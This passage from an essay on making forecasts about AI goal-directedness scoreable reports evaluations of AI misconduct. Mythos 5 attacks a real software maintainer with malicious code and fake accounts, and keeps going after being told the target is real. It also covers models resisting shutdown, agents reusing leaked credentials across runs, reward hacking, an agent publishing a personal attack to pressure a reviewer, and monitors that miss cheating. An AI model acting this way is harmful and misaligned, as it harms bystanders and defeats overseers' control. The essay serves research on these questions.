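| Broad ability arrives without goal-seeking training | 15–35% | 35–60% | 0.25–1.0 | 1.0–2.1 | Mostly seen |
| Models take instrumental steps when instructions are silent | 80–95% | 50–75% | 1.1–1.9 | 0.1–0.8 | Seen |
| Instrumental behavior survives clear instructions in most leading models | 40–70% | 5–20% | 2–14 | 0.3–0.75 | Not seen in most, seen in some |
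| Aims persist when the assigned task changes | 30–60% | 5–15% | 2–12 | 0.4–0.8 | No clear case |
| Consistency rises with capability, even on long tasks | 65–85% | 35–60% | 1.1–2.4 | 0.2–0.9 | Mixed |
| Separate runs cooperate without instructions to | 20–50% | 5–25% | 0.8–10 | 0.5–1.1 | Seen |
| Similarly capable models differ greatly in how often they break rules | 20–45% | 60–85% | 0.2–0.75 | 1.4–5.3 | Seen |

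Demand for agents separates the two views least, because people on both sides expected it. Shah, who denied that intelligence entails goals, expected economic pressure to produce goal-directed systems. People more worried about AI had said much the same. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, a blog post, says people failed to foresee that companies would release early general AI for profit and connect it to the internet. A reply to the post pointed out that Sotala and Yampolskiy in 2015, and Sotala again in 2018, had described financial incentives to deploy increasingly sophisticated systems. Someone who started at even odds between the two views would put between 49% and 56% on the default view after learning that agents sell well.

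The more fundamental reason agent products do little to separate the two views is that companies that sell agents want them to pursue goals, while the views disagree about cases in which the makers wanted something else. If a company had tried to build a system that only answered questions and found it pursuing projects of its own, that would have been much better evidence than any number of agent products.

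Language models gained their broad abilities mostly by predicting text rather than by being trained to seek goals, which modestly favors the optional view. Drexler and Shah had both argued that a system can be capable without having goals, so the optional view's range is higher. It stops at 60% because Drexler expected many specialized systems and Shah guessed that reinforcement learning would be the route past human performance. Reinforcement learning did matter a great deal for later models, so this observation is less clear now than it was in 2023.

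Instrumental behavior is informative mainly when something opposes it, such as a clear instruction to allow shutdown. After that instruction, avoiding shutdown can no longer be explained as just a way to finish the task. If the optional view is right, the behavior should then largely disappear, and it did in most of the models tested. Grok 4 is the main exception in the shutdown experiments.

Aims that outlast the assigned task would be the best evidence for the default view because they are unlikely under most versions of the optional view. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research by four frontier models. The Hugging Face agents that worked for "the collective" are the most promising candidates for having such aims, but nearly all the agents on their message board were trying to defeat the same scorer. A model with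 such an aim might hide it, so the default range stops at 60%, and not seeing such an aim lowers the odds of the default view only a little.

The evidence on consistency is split. Larger models have more coherent stated preferences, but longer attempts at a task produce more scattered errors. Greater consistency would also be compatible with both views, because a tool can become more reliable without acquiring goals.

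The ratio for cooperation across separate runs has the widest range, from slightly against the default view to strongly for it. Few of the 2019 texts discussed such cooperation, so supporters of either view would have had to guess. The Hugging Face agents weren't the only ones to cooperate. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and account credentials that agents in later runs found and reused. Finding a useful password is a weaker form of cooperation than giving up a run for the group, so someone scoring this row should say which of the two counts.

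Differences between models are the strongest evidence for the optional view. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, most of them several times. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, a later version of the Anthropic model, and zero for two other models. If capability alone produced this behavior, it should not have almost disappeared in an updated model. However, later Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested on whether they act as intended, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

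Multiplying the ratios for everything except consistency, where the evidence is mixed, gives a product between about 0.006 and 11. Starting from even odds, this would leave belief in the default view anywhere between less than 1% and 92%. Even that range is misleading, because the observations aren't independent. Training models to work in teams, for example, could affect both their cooperation and their willingness to break rules. The table is more useful for finding where a reader and an opponent differ. Two people who disagree about the Hugging Face agents may find that they gave cooperation similar odds, and that their dispute is about whether clear instructions should have worked.

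### Replaying an incident with one fact changed

Several explanations often fit a single incident equally well. Researchers can separate them with a method called counterfactual replay. They return to a point shortly before an important decision, change something the model knew, and run it many times from there. If the model behaves differently, the changed fact mattered. This is the strongest test in the debate because it can create a situation in which two explanations predict different behavior.

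AISI used it after an incident of its own in July 2026. The institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. A human reviewer rejected it. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

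Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have sincerely believed they were fictional, in which case learning that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Or completing the task might have mattered so much to its decisions that learning the truth would have made little difference. Both explanations fit the original attack.

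Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by editing the model's notes. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long task, software periodically replaces the full record with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and made its wording more neutral. They then added up to 16 edits, some suggesting and others stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They ran 25 continuations for each even number of edits from 0 to 16, 225 in total. Another program imitated the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

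Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 edits in place, the model continued the attack in each of the 25 runs. If the edits had reduced the true rate to 80%, the chance of this result would have been 0.8^25, or about 1 in 260.

The researchers also gave the model the same summaries and asked whether the attack would hurt anyone. After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. It could draw the right conclusion when asked, but this had no visible effect on what it did. This counts heavily against the explanation that the model made an honest mistake.

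A direct prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Supporters of the optional view can point to the 22 runs in which it stopped, while supporters of the default view can point to the other three, or ask why the model needed an explicit ban after being told it was attacking a stranger.

In the same setting, other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Of seven models, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. But the size of the gap depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether anyone would be harmed, only three models showed a clear gap.

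Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Replays can therefore show how much of an incident is due to the model and how much to the situation.

Replaying an incident can show that the original outcome was a fluke. Anthropic studied earlier incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests. One internal research model had stopped as soon as it realized that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed the incident, the model continued its attack in most of the runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had known that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It was much less likely to go ahead when there were clues that nobody had authorized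 the attack, so an honest mistake explains its behavior better than it explains that of Mythos 5.

If goal-directedness means acting to bring about an outcome across varied situations, the replays are evidence of it, because Mythos 5 pursued its task across many versions of the facts. They don't show that it had a goal beyond the task. Järviniemi and colleagues thought its biased reasoning probably served the assigned task, and suspected that training had favored models whose conclusions let them finish their work. Their evidence about the role of training was indirect, because they knew little about how Anthropic trained the model.

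Changing the assigned task would test the two views more directly. Suppose an agent has been collecting passwords to retrieve some protected data. Researchers could replace the task with summarizing a public document, leave more passwords within reach, and count how often the agent keeps collecting them. They would also need to give the new task to agents that had never seen the old one. If only the original agent kept collecting passwords, it might be following an unfinished plan. If the new agents also collected them, even though passwords are useless for summarizing, that would suggest an aim that comes from training and persists across tasks.

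Any replay also becomes less informative as models improve, because they may recognize the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main replay results because it suspected too often that its surroundings were simulated. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or it may attack because it correctly reasons that no one can be hurt. Its attack rate is therefore weak evidence for either the optional view (if low) or the default view (if high).

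### Theories about the end state

Some supporters of the default view could reject the whole table. A commenter on *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* described the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view as focusing on "the last AI", after the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of a machine so intelligent that people would never need to invent anything else. A theory about that machine may not predict anything about the systems of 2026. Similarly, you can predict that a marble will come to rest at the bottom of a bowl without predicting its route, so seeing it briefly roll uphill would not refute your prediction.

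This objection is sound, but it also rules out the table's evidence for the default view. If a theory makes no prediction about the path, anything seen along the path is as likely with the theory as without it, so every ratio in the table becomes 1. Someone who dismisses the obedient models of 2023 because they weren't the last AI can't then cite the Hugging Face agents as confirmation, because those agents weren't the last AI either.

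People can also adopt the end-state defense after the fact. In a 2019 blog post, Shah and a co-author worried that a household robot would break things nobody had told it to protect. A critic later imagined a robot cleaning a room without breaking a vase sometime between 2024 and 2029, and predicted that many people would then say this had never been the hard part. Another participant replied with an older comment in which someone had already argued that such work might help with cleaning robots but not obviously with superintelligence. The critic thought the comment showed only a preference for solutions that would keep working as AI improved. Still, a dated comment is the right kind of evidence, because it shows what at least one person thought before the result was known.

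A theory that covers both the end state and the path can be wrong about either. Grace's version of the coherence argument, in which systems with some goals face pressure to become more consistent, suggests that consistency should rise well before AI reaches its limit. Evidence on stated preferences can therefore support it, and evidence on long tasks can weaken it. The optional view, too, can be tested only on what it predicts. Shah's claim that an intelligent system without goals is possible does not predict what companies will build, so a decade of harmless, obedient models would not confirm it.

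## How to write forecasts about AI agency that can be scored

Some later forecasts about AI included years and numbers, which made them much easier to grade than those of 2018 and 2019. Graders still disagree, but mostly about particular claims and how to count them.

### What dated forecasts achieved

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing each year of AI development from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) divides the first three years into 35 predictions and grades each one for correctness and difficulty. Correctness is 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for unambiguously right. Difficulty runs from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for something with no trend behind it. Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score.

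By the yearly counts, 19 predictions were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. This is an impressive record for a story written before ChatGPT, especially since Kokotajlo hadn't offered it as a list of forecasts. But the grading rule favors bold predictions. A near miss at difficulty 5 scores 1 × 5 = 5, while correctly repeating the expert consensus scores 2 × 2 = 4. Kokotajlo also gave no probabilities for the individual predictions, so nobody can tell how confident he was in the ones he got wrong.

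He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that Alexander used to explain the Hugging Face incident. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), a project by someone who works on business uses of AI in Hamburg, extracted 53 predictions from it. Their status in April 2026 was:

| Status | Predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

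The tracker's headline figure is that 51% of the predictions are confirmed, ahead or on track. It would be 26% if only the confirmed ones counted, or 87% if the 22 that are emerging or untestable were left out, so a critic and a supporter could quote different numbers and both be accurate.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%. The overall figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. A plain average over individual predictions would have been 75%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, so the paper averaged over categories. Time horizons were growing at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace,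 because the graph originally published had an error.

None of this is much evidence about who was right in the dispute over the scenario. One skeptic wrote that his technical expectations differed from the scenario only from the start of 2027. Any success before then was about equally likely on both views, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Graders can also disagree about a very concrete text. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. The evaluation *How did Leopold do* named AI revenue as his clearest miss, since he had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. A commenter thought an error of less than a factor of two wasn't so bad. Another commenter built a scorecard whose clearest miss was his claim that open-source models would fade. It marked three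 predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade.

The scorecard lists in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to change the criteria later. It also notes that the most concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so any scorecard will favor them over strategic claims that may matter more. This bias is serious for forecasts about AI agency, because a grader can check a company's revenue in an afternoon but not whether its models have aims of their own.

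### Grading by AI

In summer 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked Claude models how prescient several early texts on AI safety had been, including Omohundro's paper on AI drives. According to his summary of their assessment of the paper, some of the drives have appeared, although AI systems are not built as Omohundro expected. Muehlhauser had told the models to look for errors in their assessments, but he hadn't vetted the results himself.

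Unvetted grading of this kind is a quick way to find claims that a person can then check. It can't settle whether a model that avoids shutdown to finish some math problems has one of Omohundro's drives, because the answer depends on whether a drive has to persist after the task ends. Muehlhauser's prompt asked how accurate the text seemed and gave no rule for deciding, so the AI had to pick a definition, and that choice largely determines the grade.

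The evaluator of *What 2026 Looks Like* compared grades from OpenAI's o3-mini with a human's. They differed by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale for correctness, and o3-mini graded one prediction about 2030 as though the year had already happened. It also missed the prediction most relevant to agency, which was that the AIs of 2024 wouldn't cleverly deceive people and so would give no obvious warning, though it found two predictions that the human had missed. Newer models that can search the web should be much better at checking facts, but they still can't look up what a forecast meant by a term it didn't define.

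### Three old claims as questions

The 2019 claims could have been written as scoreable questions. In the versions below, three judges would decide each question from published results. Each side would choose one judge, and those two would choose the third.

| Claim | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drexler: efficient systems will leave out abilities their task doesn't need | By the end of 2023, will a company sell one trained network that passes a simulated US bar exam and solves at least half the problems in a published programming test? | Yes, in March 2023 |
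| LeCun: simple safeguards will be enough | By the end of 2025, in a test of at least ten commercial models, will half or more avoid shutdown in over 10% of runs despite an instruction to allow it? | No |
| Shah: reinforcement learning agents will pursue goals only within the episode | By the end of 2026, will outside investigators document three agents that gave up their own runs to help others, without a human telling them to? | Yes |

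GPT-4 resolves the question in the first row, and a "yes" counts against Drexler's forecast about specialized systems. To answer that question in 2019, he would have had to say whether he was predicting what companies could do or what the leading ones would do.

The answer for LeCun's claim depends on the threshold. Palisade tested 13 models, and resistance after an instruction to allow shutdown was largely limited to Grok 4. If the question had asked about any model rather than half, the answer would have been "yes". Neither threshold is obviously right, so the two sides need to choose one before the test.

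The question for Shah resolves "yes" because of the Hugging Face agents, but a judge could hesitate because most of the known volunteers had little budget left and so gave up almost nothing. A stricter question would require that an agent still had a reasonable chance of passing, but the published evidence might not be enough to answer it. Anyone who writes these questions now also knows what happened, and hardly anyone in 2019 would have thought to ask about agents sacrificing their runs for each other.

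### Four questions for 2027 to 2030

The questions below use six leading models, meaning the best public model from each of six developers, chosen from a ranking that both sides agree on before testing. The UK AI Security Institute could run the first three tests.

1. By 31 December 2028, will at least two of the six models collect passwords, money or computing power in 5% or more of runs on each of five unrelated tasks for which these things are useless? Each model gets 500 runs per task, and every run starts fresh. This tests for persistent aims.
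2. By 31 December 2027, will at least three of the six get around a shutdown or an access limit in 5% or more of 500 runs, after clear instructions that respecting it matters more than finishing the task? This tests instrumental behavior under clear instructions.
3. By 31 December 2029, will at least three of the six make the same choice in 80% or more of 500 two-option dilemmas, whether they meet the dilemma in a questionnaire, in a short office task, or after many hours of work? A model that chose at random would match across all three contexts 25% of the time.
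4. By 31 December 2030, will two independent teams each find a pattern of activity inside a capable agent that they can alter to change which outcome it pursues? The change must work in 80% or more of tasks the team hadn't used to find the pattern, and the agent must be nearly as good at reaching the new outcome as the old one. Three researchers who study the insides of neural networks would judge the results.

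The last condition in the question about internal goals is meant to separate a goal from a skill. In Hubinger and colleagues' maze example, a team would have to make the agent head for red objects instead of doors without making it worse at navigating. If the agent got lost, the team might have damaged its map of the maze rather than changed its goal.

Thresholds should account for what models already do. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, five models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1% of runs on hacking tasks that had clear rules. A question based only on whether models would break a rule in 5% of runs would therefore have been settled before anyone made a forecast. The shutdown question's condition is harder to meet because the instructions explicitly rank the limit above the task.

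Some answers would be stronger evidence than others. If an agent collected useless passwords on every task, that would strongly support the default view. Consistent choices would support it only slightly. Finding an internal goal would fit both views, because an assigned goal may also be represented internally. But later forecasters could then ask about the internal goal, which would be better than asking about behavior.

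### Scoring the shutdown question

Suppose a supporter of the default view gives a 55% chance of "yes" on the shutdown question and a supporter of the optional view gives 15%. Their Brier scores, the squared errors of their probabilities, would be:

| Outcome | Default view (55%) | Optional view (15%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 | (0.15 − 1)² = 0.7225 |
| No | (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025 | (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225 |

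Lower scores are better, so the default view leads by 0.52 if the answer is "yes" and trails by 0.28 if it is "no". Its supporter, who believes "yes" is 55% likely, expects an average lead of 0.55 × 0.52 − 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.16. The supporter of the optional view also expects to lead by 0.16, because each supporter's expected lead is always the square of the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.40².

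The rule helps in choosing questions. If one side gave a 90% probability that companies would sell agents in large numbers and the other gave 80%, each would expect a lead of only 0.10² = 0.01. One question with a 40-point gap gives each side the same expected lead as sixteen questions with a 10-point gap.

Even so, luck could easily decide a single question. If every question had the same two probabilities as the shutdown question and the outcomes were independent, the side with the right probabilities would need about 25 questions if it held the default view, or 13 if it held the optional view, before its expected lead was twice the typical scatter. In practice it could take more. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022 with 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions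 that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) were about equally accurate overall. The two groups had disagreed sharply about the danger from AI, and the 38 results did not show which of them to trust.

Both sides also need to specify which date's probabilities will be scored. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had expected slower progress than *AI 2027*, found that three of the scenario's authors moved toward its position during 2025 and two of them moved back in early 2026. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but without a set date, a forecaster can later cite whichever estimate turned out best.

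### Forecasts with a condition

Some supporters of the default view think today's models are too weak to test it. They can still make a forecast that applies only if AI reaches a stated level. For example, they could forecast whether the shutdown question will resolve "yes" within a year if a public model completes at least half of a set of tasks that take skilled people a month. Someone might say 70% if a model reaches that level and 20% if none does. If they think the condition is 50% likely to be met, their overall forecast is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. If no model reaches that level by the deadline, the 70% forecast isn't scored.

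This makes people say how far below the limit of capability their theory starts to apply, which the 2019 texts left out. They could also forecast how cheating varies with capability. CyberScoop reports that the UK institute found no relation between a model's capability and how often it cheated, so someone who expects a relation to appear could name the year.

Conditional forecasts are less useful when the final outcome is far away. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a set of questions on a public forecasting site, asks whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, then asks again assuming that some earlier event does or doesn't happen. The questions about earlier events may resolve fairly soon, but most of today's forecasters will never see their final score.

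The questions come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, a study in which researchers interviewed 24 people and wrote 75 questions about events that would change their estimates of AI risk. Eight superforecasters compared questions resolving by 2030 and judged these, on average, nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites. The method took a lot of work, and one of its results is easy to misread because a conditional forecast combines the effect of an event with what the event reveals about the world. Experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if a serious warning incident happened, though one reader pointed out that such an incident might itself make people more careful.

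*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* raises another problem, which is that people who disagree often divide up the world differently. A supporter of the default view may think mainly about what training rewards, while a supporter of the optional view may think about which products companies choose to build. A list of questions based on one picture may leave out what matters most in the other.

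### Tests that opponents agree on

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand what each result would mean. The best example on AI risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and estimated how each answer would change their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

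The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. However, the institute had picked the skeptics for their low estimates, so it is less surprising that they were hard to persuade.

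One of the best questions asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median skeptic 1%. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

A question about instrumental convergence did worse. It asked whether, by 2030, at least four peer-reviewed examples would show AI models in different domains independently developing the same instrumental goals. The concerned group's median was 65% and the skeptics' was 14%. A gap that large would make the question excellent for comparing the two groups' accuracy. But the median participant in each group said the answer would not change their estimate of catastrophe at all. One skeptic thought a positive answer would just mean people wouldn't trust AI to act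 as an agent, and one concerned participant said everything depended on who judged the examples.

People who want to settle the argument about agency therefore need to check whether their forecasts on a question differ and whether the answer would change either person's view. The shutdown question passes the first check, but a supporter of the optional view could still attribute a "yes" to a flaw in current training methods. It would help if each written forecast included the probability they would give their view after each possible outcome.

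Adversarial collaborations in other fields offer some encouragement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. They reported mostly minor personal conflicts and better debates after publication. They said the projects seldom produced a clear winner and usually led to a deeper understanding that combined both perspectives. All 29 had completed their projects, so the survey doesn't measure how often opponents give up halfway.

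### Judges

Forecasters who grade themselves honestly can still be too generous. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) first gave an A to its author's prediction that someone from the rationalist or effective altruist communities would commit a serious crime to slow down an AI company, citing the Zizians, a small group linked to several killings. After readers objected that the killings had nothing to do with stopping AI research, he cut the grade to D+. He had focused on the striking event and overlooked the motive, which made the prediction specific.

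Regular self-grading is still better than none. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) continues a yearly series whose publishers grade their forecasts the following year. One of the 2027 forecasts is that an agent will fail half as often on new tasks after a month of working for customers, with the underlying model unchanged. The forecast has a date and a threshold, but an outside judge would need to know which tasks count as new.

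Before judging a forecast about agency, the judges should practice on invented cases. Both sides could write ten short ones, such as an agent that saves a password and never uses it, and have each judge rule on them separately. If the judges disagree on four of the ten, the question needs rewriting. Fixing the wording is much easier at this stage because nobody knows yet which side it will help.

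### Resolvers that exist, and what spoils them

A resolver is the person or organization whose findings decide a question. Several now publish regular figures on AI agents. The safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives GPT-6.2 Astra the lowest reward-hacking rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. At the other end, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. Gray Swan funds the evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has also developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it grades.

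The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has a similar measure called CheatBench. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, CheatBench puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11%, the lowest of any model, with the next best at 39%. A forecast that Opus 5.5 would cheat in less than 5% of runs would be right by Gray Swan's figures but not by CheatBench's. Both sets of figures could be accurate because they come from different tasks, so a forecast has to name the test as well as the behavior.

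*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) could suit questions about longer work. It gave 13 models tasks with possible shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the grading code, and it can link tasks into chains to imitate longer projects. But all these resolvers mainly measure cheating. They can't settle whether a model has aims that persist when its task changes, since a model can cheat on every task just to raise its score on that task.

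UK AISI uses an AI monitor to search for cheating in its own tests and treats the results as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. If false alarms are rare, a lower bound can show that the cheating rate was above a threshold, but not that it was below one. A question about whether the rate exceeded a threshold can therefore be resolved as "no" only if people also check a random sample of the runs that the monitor passed as clean.

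Models that recognize tests are a more serious problem. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, warned that training may accidentally teach models to evade monitors. A model can also spoil a test by finding the answers. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found that GPT-5 had solved hacking challenges using solutions posted online. Forecasters can agree in advance to void a question if, say, a model mentions being tested in more than a fifth of its runs. They would also need a rule for models that suspect a test but don't mention it, and nobody has a good one yet.

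Benchmarks change too. *AI 2027* forecast coding time horizons but none of the other benchmarks its authors consider especially important for tracking progress, because those didn't exist when it was written. Anyone writing a question that runs to 2030 should name a fixed version of a test, store a copy, and specify who picks a replacement if every model gets a perfect score.

Companies may also act on the measure. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top" on safety. That would be good for users but could make a forecast's result misleading. Suppose a developer trains its model on the published scenarios, and cheating falls from 40% to 2% on those but only to 30% on similar scenarios that Gray Swan kept private. Judged by the published figure, the problem would look nearly solved. Resolving the forecast on the private scenarios would avoid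 this. It would also make the result more informative, because the optional view predicts that cheating will fall sharply on those scenarios after a deliberate effort to reduce it.

### Whether precise questions miss what matters

Many people who worry about AI agency think questions like these replace the real issue with something easier to count. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this objection after defining existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse of the population or the economy. A commenter named Ryan wrote that the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he expected. In most of them, the economy would grow rapidly and many people would survive, but AI systems would control nearly everything. The institute replied that it had tried broader definitions but struggled to find satisfying criteria.

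Real incidents can also fall outside every planned test. Anthropic describes an AI agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. After a volunteer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This incident would not count under any of the four questions above, though it is clearly relevant to how agents pursue goals.

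The objection is right about any single question. Forecasters can reduce the problem by asking several questions that test the same idea in different ways, so that a theory has to do reasonably well on all of them. They can also keep the vague idea but specify who decides. For instance, they could ask whether, in December 2030, at least two of three named judges will say that the most capable public models pursue aims nobody assigned to them. Each judge can weigh tests, incidents and any other evidence available by then. The answer will depend on the judges' opinions, but it will come at a set time, and each side can give a probability now.

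The institute's participants found a similar question useful. For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn would be whether people they respected had changed their minds about AI risk by 2030.
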